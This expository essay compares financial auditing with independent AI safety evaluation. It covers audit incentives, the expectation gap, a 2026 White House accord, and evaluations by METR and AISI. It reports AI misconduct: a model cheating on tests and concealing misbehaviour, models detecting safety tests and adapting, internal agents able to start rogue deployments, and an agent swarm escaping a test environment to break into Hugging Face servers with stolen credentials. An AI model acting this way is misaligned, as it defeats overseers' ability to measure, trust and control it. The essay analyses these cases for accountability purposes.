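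Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but measurements at the plants showed that 59% did. Reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest people.

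Under the old rules, a neighbor who dismissed the particulate audits as worthless would have been nearly right. Of every 100 plants, 41 complied with the limit, but auditors passed 93. If all seven failures were genuine, a pass raised the chance that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%. If the 80% reduction in false reports is applied to the same 100 plants, about 10 false passes remain instead of 52, and a pass raises the chance of compliance to about 80%.

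Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old one. The largest cuts came from the heaviest polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once the reports were accurate.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't cleanly show how much each contributed. Random assignment, for instance, might do little without the repeat checks. The experiment also took place in one industry and one state, where auditors measured known pollutants against fixed legal limits.

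Above all, the researchers measured honesty by comparing reports with emissions, but did not ask people living near the plants whether they trusted the new audits more or had heard of them. In the two-verifier model, the reform raised the true value of h, but a resident's estimate of h would have risen only if they had heard about the reform and believed it.

### Comfort and knowledge

The British accounting scholar Michael Power doubts that auditing deserves its reputation, even when nobody lies. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) examines how audits spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often can't observe what people care about, such as whether patients are getting good care. They can more easily check whether a hospital has procedures for monitoring care and keeps records of following them. Organizations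 respond by producing procedures and records that can be audited. A favorable report then reassures people, but they may learn little from it about the patients' care.

Power also argued that auditing is hard to discredit. No one can directly observe how much error an audit has prevented, so its general effectiveness is unclear. When an audit fails badly, people tend to blame the particular auditor and call for more auditing. The response to Enron, five years after the book, fits this pattern quite well. The auditing firm was disgraced, and Sarbanes-Oxley added a new layer of inspection, though the law's defenders could answer that this layer did some good. The public may also read more into a favorable opinion than the auditor intends, a problem known as the expectation gap.

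Minnis (2011), *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, provides good evidence against Power that people who rely on accounts believe audited ones more than unaudited ones. Minnis studied private American companies, which can choose whether to have an audit. Lenders charged the audited companies less interest and gave more weight to their accounts in setting the rate. This alone would not refute Power, who expects audits to produce comfort, but Minnis also found that audited accounts better predicted a company's future cash flows, so the lenders were right to rely on them more.

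Part of the effect may come from the decision to be audited. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, studied British private companies after a 2004 legal change freed many of them from compulsory audits. Credit ratings rose for companies that continued to be audited, even though they had also been audited before the change, and fell for those that stopped being audited. Once audits were optional, choosing one became a sign that a company had nothing to hide.

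Power's criticism is strongest when auditors examine procedures because they cannot examine the outcome itself. Auditors of an AI model's safety are in a similar position.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino reported that the accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems are fixed.

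The promises are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce them, Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). For now, Trump expects the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The large accounting firms reviewed each other in much the same way, as when Deloitte reviewed Andersen.

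The accord itself set no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been fixed for the auditors to finish their work. The companies are also due to hire the auditors a month before they must have standards for the controls the auditors will assess.

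The accord leaves open who may call themselves an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise while hiring a firm that helped design the controls under review, or while agreeing with its auditor on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before work begins and to undergo independent quality review. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that without rules for auditors, careless firms may undercut careful ones. Both writers have an interest in the outcome. Desai's company sells AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would probably bring it business. Their warning is still consistent with what happened in Gujarat, where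 plants that chose their own auditors got reports that suited them.

Power's argument applies almost exactly to the accord. The outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, not whether its models are safe. A developer could have excellent controls and still have a dangerous model if nobody yet knows how to detect the danger. Some commercial products combine both kinds of check. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and a company called AIUC that pairs an examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

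The public doesn't learn much about any one company from its signing of the accord either. In Lennox and Pittman's study, a voluntary audit was informative because some companies declined it. All six of these companies made the same promise, on the same day and beside the president, so the public can't use it to tell the careful developers from the rest. Their next steps may reveal more, particularly if some hire demanding auditors and publish the reports while others do not.

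### Verifiers who take no fee

Some of the best-known AI evaluators are not paid by developers. The British AI Security Institute is publicly funded. METR relies mainly on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. The table compares these arrangements with those in accounting and in Gujarat.

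| Verifier | Who chooses it | Who pays it | What the checked party can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a US listed company | Independent board committee | The company | Future contracts |
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The plant | The plant | Future contracts |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Random draw | Common pool | Very little |
| Outside auditor under the 2026 accord | The developer | The developer | Future contracts |
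| British AI Security Institute | Government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Early access to models |
| METR | Agreement with the developer | Mainly donors | Access to models and free computing |

A verifier that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. An accounting firm that loses one client can still audit others, but an institute that exists to test the most capable models before release has only a handful of companies to work with. The British institute has already gone without early access to Mythos 5.1. Its sabotage study showed that dependence has not kept it quiet, but a skeptic can't tell whether an evaluator softened any findings to stay on good terms with a developer.

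A verifier paid with public money depends on the government. CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be independent, but its staff report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House has also made the accord its main answer to public worries about AI. People who think the White House wants good news from the industry have a reason to discount the center's favorable results, while those who think it wants leverage over a particular company may discount unfavorable ones.

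### Which conflicts carry over

Auditors hired under the accord face the same conflict of interest as Andersen did with Enron. The developer picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. Sarbanes-Oxley made an independent board committee responsible for hiring auditors, whereas the accord's committee receives the auditor's reports and oversees the response. The ban on selling consulting to an audit client doesn't cover AI safety work. An AI auditor may also depend more on each client than Andersen as a whole depended on Enron, because so few companies build frontier models. The accord has only six signatories, so a specialist firm that lost one as a client could lose a large part of its business.

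Verifiers can also have personal ties to the companies they check. Enron employed former Andersen accountants, including its chief accounting officer, and AI evaluators come from a similarly small pool of people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience helps qualify them to test such systems and is not evidence of bias, but an outsider who already suspects the industry may still see them as part of it.

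Financial auditing and AI evaluation also differ in other ways, mostly to the disadvantage of AI. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to find another one and tell investors about the change, while an AI developer can go without an evaluator. An accounting firm signs an attestation, and regulators can fine it or bar it from practice if the work was negligent. Most AI evaluators sign nothing comparable, so they have less to lose from a false pass. Accounting firms also saw Andersen collapse after it lost its reputation, whereas no AI evaluator has yet had a failure on that scale.

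Random repeat checks like those used in Gujarat should be easier to carry out on AI evaluations than on factory chimneys, provided the developer allows them. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different readings. But a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it submitted, and a second team can run the same tests on it months later.

Nobody yet knows whether the public will believe auditors hired under the accord. The Quinnipiac poll that found so little trust in AI company leaders does not measure reactions to the deal. Its results came out the day after the signing, but the interviews took place from 24 to 27 September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), and ended two days before the accord was signed.

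## What auditors certify and what people hear

Even an independent auditor can disappoint the public, because an audit may cover less than people care about. Accountants have called this problem the *expectation gap* since 1974, when Carl Liggio, then general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, used the term for the difference between the performance accountants expect of themselves and the performance users of accounts expect of them.

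*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), published by ACCA, a global professional body for accountants, divides the gap into three parts. The public may misunderstand what auditors do (a *knowledge gap*), auditors may do less than their standards require (a *performance gap*), and the public may want more than the standards require (an *evolution gap*). Better explanations might close a knowledge gap, but they would not satisfy someone who had lost money through a bad audit.

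ACCA defines the whole expectation gap, the sum of its parts, as the difference between what people think auditors do and what they want auditors to do. Someone who wrongly believes that auditors catch every fraud, and wants them to, has no expectation gap by this definition, yet the next big fraud will come as a shock.

### What a clean opinion means

International auditing standards require an auditor to obtain *reasonable assurance* that the accounts as a whole are free from *material misstatement*, whether through fraud or error. Reasonable assurance is a high degree of confidence but not certainty, because auditors check only samples and can be fooled by forged documents. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

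Suppose a company reports a profit of £20 million. Its auditor might set the materiality threshold at £1 million, using the common rule of thumb of 5% of profit. If a clerk has stolen £200,000 through false invoices, the auditor may never look at those invoices and can still properly sign a clean opinion. If the company has recorded £3 million of profit on sales that never took place, the accounts are materially wrong. The auditor plans the work to catch errors of that size, but may miss this one if managers and a customer faked the paperwork together.

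The company might also fail after losing its largest customer, even if the £20 million figure is accurate. Auditors consider whether a company can stay in business, usually over the following year, but they don't vouch for its business model.

### What ACCA asked the public

In late 2018 ACCA asked 1,000 people whether they agreed that no companies would fail "if auditors did their job as they should". City AM's *The public still doesn't understand audit* reported that 48% agreed and that 65% wanted audits to evolve to prevent collapses. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA research reveals nearly half of public believe auditors 'could prevent company failures'* reported that 41% in the same survey thought auditors should always detect and report any fraud. ACCA's 2019 report covered 1,000 people in each of 11 countries. Overall, 55% agreed with the statement about company failures. Agreement reached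 75% in Malaysia, but most people in Canada and New Zealand disagreed.

ACCA inferred that the 55% who agreed with the statement believed existing auditing standards, if followed, would prevent company failures. But the statement didn't mention standards, and someone who thinks auditors should warn of trouble could agree with it without misunderstanding what auditors do now.

ACCA also asked respondents to choose the best of four descriptions of an auditor's role. Only 34% chose correctly, and in Britain 25%, which is what random guessing would produce. But many of those who chose wrongly may have had roughly the right idea, because the correct answer was that an auditor "gives an opinion" on the accounts, and one of the wrong answers was that an auditor "verifies" that they contain no material mistakes.

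Older research provides clearer evidence of a misunderstanding. Quick (2020), in *The audit expectation gap*, reviewed the academic literature, including a 1994 survey of American investors by Epstein and Geiger. In that survey, 47% wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors. Even more, 71%, wanted it for material fraud, although Quick points out that auditors are more likely to miss a fraud than an honest mistake because someone is trying to hide it.

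### Longer reports and better-informed readers

Teaching people about audits seems to correct some mistakes. Among the studies Quick reviewed, one from Ireland found that students misunderstood auditors' duties and reports less after a course or module in auditing. American students moved closer to auditors' views after a course, but significant differences remained. In Bangladesh, education narrowed the gap overall, but lessons about accounting scandals gave students some new unreasonable expectations. ACCA found that 46% of people who correctly identified the auditor's role were satisfied with auditors' present responsibility for fraud, compared with 18% of those who thought that auditors verify the accuracy of accounts. People who already work in finance may account for some of that difference. Quick considers education promising but sees no way to educate the millions of people who rely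 on audits.

Longer audit reports have a more mixed record. In a 1991 British study, an expanded report changed how business students saw audits, but it also raised their expectations about matters it did not cover. Australian researchers found in 1994 that new wording removed some differences between auditors' and users' views but created others. A 1997 British study found that an expanded report narrowed the gap between the two groups without opening new ones, though on some points readers' views moved further from those of auditors. Most of these readers were students or finance professionals. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has observed that most people will never read an audit opinion.

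Even a perfect explanation would leave much of the gap. In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Porter attributed only 34% of it to unreasonable expectations. Half came from duties that people could reasonably expect of auditors but that the standards did not require, and 16% came from work that people thought fell below the standards.

### When a company collapses after a clean report

ACCA observes that the expectation gap returns with every new corporate failure. The earlier model of honest and dishonest verifiers helps explain why. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a company's auditor is honest. They think an honest auditor would pass only 10% of companies that are about to fail, while a dishonest one would pass all of them. If the company collapses after a clean opinion, they should then be only 47% sure that the auditor is honest.

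A second person, also 90% sure that the auditor is honest, knows that the opinion covers only the accounts and has good reason to think they were accurate. An honest auditor would pass 95% of accurate accounts, so this person's estimate barely changes. Both people are reasoning correctly from what they took the opinion to mean. If most of the public understands the opinion as the first person does, auditors will lose the public's trust whenever a company with accurate accounts fails, even if every audit met its standard.

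Outsiders often can't tell at first whether the accounts were accurate. City AM connected ACCA's findings with public anger over Carillion, a British government contractor that collapsed in January 2018, and over a £40 million shortfall in the accounts of the café chain Patisserie Valerie. Britain's audit regulator later fined the auditors in both cases for poor work, but KPMG's £21 million fine over Carillion did not come until 2023. People who blamed the auditors in 2018 may have misunderstood what an audit is for, but they were right that something had gone wrong.

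This is why some critics distrust the idea of an expectation gap. CMA's *Appendix C to audit market study update paper* records that some respondents attributed public concern about audits entirely to the gap and thought audit quality might be high. *Auditing with Accountability* instead describes an "accountability gap" between what the public might legitimately expect and what audits deliver. ACCA acknowledges that some accountants may have used the public's ignorance as a reason to resist change.

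### What four AI evaluations covered

AI evaluators may soon have the same trouble. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the science and the evaluators' independence. No one appears to have published a survey of what the public thinks a safety evaluation establishes, so the last column of the table below is a guess at what a hurried reader might conclude.

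The table covers four publications from 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), described tests of the model's hacking ability. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined AI agents that four developers were using internally. In June, METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a "Safety Index" on 1 December.

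| Evaluation | What the evaluators examined | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking exercises and attacks on two simulated networks with no active defenders | The model can't break into well-defended networks |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly what the model can do, not whether it behaves as intended | Independent experts found the model safe |
| METR on four developers | Whether internal AI agents could run without permission and withstand efforts to stop them, from 16 February to 16 March | AI companies have their systems under control |
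| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | How well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones | A high score means a safe model |

At least one publication drew the conclusion in the first row. Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, a 32-step takeover of a company network, in three of ten attempts. Because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this uncertainty as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", which AISI had not tested.

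The result also went out of date quickly. In April, Mythos Preview had failed to complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower. By May, AISI had received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the first network in six. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, Anthropic gave the much stronger of the two versions of Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its limited-access program. The April report therefore probably described a weaker model than the one these participants were using.

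METR had a different difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol when it tried to estimate the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The model cheated so often, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden shortcuts, that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR also warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

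The report on four developers was partly unfavorable. METR thought that the developers' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that for risks of this kind, periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

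Readers may also credit outside evaluators with work they never did. A 2012 American study in Quick's review found that many investors, including professionals, wrongly believed that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements. An AI developer's system card makes the same mistake easy, because it can present a few results from outside evaluators among many of the developer's own.

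### Finding no danger and showing safety

When evaluators find no bad behavior, they have shown only that it is uncommon under the conditions of the test. Suppose a model runs once through each of 297 scenarios, the number AISI wrote for its sabotage study, and never sabotages anything. A model that sabotaged 1% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of a clean record, so the test is reasonably good evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a rate of 0.5% would have a clean record almost a quarter of the time. If a company gave that model 100,000 similar tasks, it could expect about 500 acts of sabotage. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of a financial auditor's materiality threshold, the size above which an error is considered important.

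Extending the result to ordinary use requires further assumptions. METR's 2025 risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assumed, among other things, that training had not given the model a reason to hide relevant information, and METR cited OpenAI's assertion to that effect. Evaluators must also assume that the model did not recognize the test, but OpenAI says its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

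An evaluation that finds less misbehavior can even be more worrying. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehavior, but took some comfort from how openly it did so, because a developer that catches such behavior would probably catch something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if it saw much less misbehavior in future models, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Someone waiting to hear that a model is safe would probably find this baffling.

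### Who has to prove what

Some critics think that AI evaluation starts from the wrong default. A developer may build and release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, so the burden of proof falls on the public and on the nonprofits and government institutes that test models on its behalf. Leading AI researchers have warned that the technology could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely that is. Given this, the critics argue that a company should have to prove that its work is safe, and stop if it can't. They also fear that the public takes evaluators' calm technical reports as reassurance. AISI has said that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

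Defenders of evaluations reply that only legislators can shift the burden of proof, and that a law requiring proof of safety needs workable tests. In the United States, a 1938 law first required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe, and a 1962 law first required them to show that it worked. Both laws followed public disasters. Evaluators can develop methods now and have them ready when legislators act. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

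METR has also begun to put more of the burden of proof on developers. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's newer proposal, *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, would have developers help produce evidence about misbehavior inside the company and about whether their AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught. In both cases the developer has to supply evidence for an outsider to judge, but it can still release its model after an unfavorable review.

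The main disagreement is over what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. At present, an inconclusive test doesn't prevent a release, but it would if developers had to prove safety, as critics want. Nobody yet knows how to prove that the most capable models are safe, so this requirement would halt their development for now, which many of the critics want. People who hear only that a model "passed its safety tests" may assume that the developer has already met a burden of proof like a drug maker's.

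### Would audit cards help?

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one remedy, a standard summary of each evaluation. The summary should state who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It should also justify their choices and set out their assumptions and the limits of the findings.

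Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they provided this information, using a scale of 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.30 for limitations and 1.25 for scope, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the evaluators were selected and paid. None listed the conditions that would make its findings obsolete.

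A card would give specialists much of what they need to judge an evaluation, but its effect on the public is doubtful. Staufer and colleagues did not test the cards on readers. Experts they interviewed said that even policymakers, who lack time and technical knowledge, often read evaluation reports only at a high level. A clear statement of limits did not stop Help Net Security from misreporting AISI's findings. The accounting studies suggest that a card would correct some of its readers' mistakes, but might also make them more confident about things it did not mention. Research for Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) recorded a related worry that widening audits could make non-financial or unaudited information seem more certain than it is. Staufer and colleagues concede that cards would also take up evaluators' time.

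An evaluator could state that its results apply only to the version it tested and expire when the developer changes the model. None of the 20 reports includes this statement, though it may be the most useful one for the public. It is short enough to fit in a news story, and for Mythos Preview it would have mattered within about a month.

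## Evidence the public is not allowed to see

Readers can learn from a summary card that an evaluator relied on confidential material, but not what the material was. In AI evaluation, that material is often the strongest evidence. Outsiders then have to judge by the published conclusion, the evaluator's reputation and whatever the two sides reveal about their agreement.

### Why evaluators keep secrets

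Developers keep material from the public for several reasons. They treat their training methods as trade secrets. A description of a company's security weaknesses would help an attacker, and a transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous is itself dangerous. Findings about what speeds up research could help rivals catch up. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave malicious use and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. It said it would instead give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and conclusions, and that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's.

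Evaluators also have their own secrets. If they published their test questions, developers could train the next model on them, and a high score would then mean little. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that reviews AI companies' safety claims, distinguishes these secrets from the companies' and asks whether a report's conclusion depends on facts it does not state. If a report states a fact, readers only have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying about it, but if it says "based on private facts, things look ok", they have to trust the evaluator's judgment as well.

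In February, METR (2026) described how it protects the information developers share with it. It sorts this information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New employees practice deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR warns them that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. Employees may use only public information when they comment on a developer. Developers would probably share much less without these rules, but the rules also mean outsiders can learn nothing from a METR employee's silence about a company.

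### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, a company's systems could improve faster than outsiders can examine them. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff.

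METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and staff use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models, although METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

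METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

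When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

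### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the table, the hidden items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

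The unredacted evidence is consistent with almost no acceleration, since the benchmark range extends to 1.1. METR's confidence in a higher figure rests partly on material that readers cannot see. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks matters even more for the future, because bottlenecks could stop the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) regretted that redaction but accepted the redactions as a whole if there would have been no report without them. Mowshowitz also wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

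METR's access let it tell the public something that outside readers could not have found out. In August, Anthropic reported in a published risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

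A verifier that always sided with its host would not have published that criticism, so the criticism should raise a skeptic's estimate of METR's honesty. The effect should be smaller for people who think Anthropic wants to look powerful, because they may see even an alarming finding of rapid progress as good publicity for a company about to sell shares.

METR disclosed several facts that a suspicious reader would want to know. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and new capabilities. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. By Brinsa's account, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would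 be ideal".

On 27 November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research and development at the company. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The chair, Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but not for withholding them from a committee with a duty to scrutinize the risks.

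### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company depend on its employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and at least one of them linked the dismissal to METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported both sides.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the three had mishandled.

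EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the firings as part of a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said that Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

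Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while telling an evaluator something important, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make future evaluations less informative. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about them, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who are unsure what the rules allow may tell an evaluator less. The evaluator might never notice, and its report would look the same to the public as one based on fuller answers.

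### An unpublished testing framework

The US government has withheld more than Anthropic did. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not release the updated framework for its voluntary tests of frontier models. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, this would keep the public from knowing which companies the framework covers, the criteria for judging their models, which "trusted partners" may get early access, and the reasoning behind any outcome. The results would also stay private.

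Cato acknowledges a case for some secrecy, since details of an evaluation could help someone carry out a cyberattack with AI, but argues that the government could withhold those details and publish the rest. It's hard to see how a hacker would benefit from knowing which companies take part or how the government defines a "covered model". The case for secrecy is stronger for detailed test criteria, which Cato also wants published. Developers who know the exact tests might train their models to pass them without making them safer.

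In Cato's view, outside evaluations are mainly meant to give the public some confidence in a developer's claims, and secret ones can't. People could suspect that a company won approval through political connections. They could also suspect politics when the government blocks a model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

That second suspicion makes a failing report less convincing. In the earlier model, a dishonest verifier always reported a pass, so a failing report was almost conclusive and cut a skeptic's belief in safety from 30% to about 2%. A dishonest verifier might instead decide by politics and be as likely to fail a model as to pass it, whether or not the model is safe. With the same 60% chance of honesty and the same test, a failing report then lowers belief only to about 12%. A pass raises it to 56%, a little more than before, because this verifier fails some unsafe models.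 Secrecy would therefore make it harder for the government to warn the public about a dangerous model.

### Evidence, reasoning and terms

Secrecy can cover the *evidence* a verifier examined, the *reasoning* from that evidence to a conclusion, or the *terms* on what the verifier may see and say. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, readers could see the terms and much of the reasoning but little of the best evidence. Under the White House framework, as Cato describes it, the public sees none of the three.

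In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues for publishing evidence. Cotra writes that readers will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. If the evidence is published, other scientists can form their own views and can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra admits that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

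The earlier model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 95% chance that an evaluator is honest but only a 65% chance that its judgment is sound, and that an evaluator with poor judgment would report a pass whatever it saw. If the evidence is secret, the skeptic has to rely on both, so the chance of a reliable report is about 62%. Even a perfect test could then raise the skeptic's belief in safety only from 30% to 53%. If the evaluator publishes the evidence and the skeptic can assess it, the skeptic has to rely only on the evaluator's honesty, and a perfect test could raise that belief to 90%. A skeptic who can't assess the evidence benefits from its publication only if people they trust assess it for them.

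Published reasoning helps even when the evidence stays secret. METR said its figure of 80% was a guess. If it had published only the number, readers might have mistaken it for a measurement. An expert can also notice a faulty step in an argument without seeing all the data behind it.

Readers need to know the terms of an agreement to interpret everything else, and a developer loses little by publishing them because they contain few trade secrets. METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended on what was missing. In its spring report on four developers, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By comparing the statements about the two reports, a reader can tell that the November report depended more heavily on hidden evidence. Without such statements, a complete report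 could look the same as one stripped of important evidence. An agreement that let a developer block publication would be worse, because the public might never learn that there had been an evaluation.

### Why people rely on confidential company audits

Company auditors keep nearly all their evidence private. Their working papers contain bank confirmations, samples of transactions and notes of disagreements with managers. Shareholders receive a report of only a few pages, but lenders and investors still rely on it.

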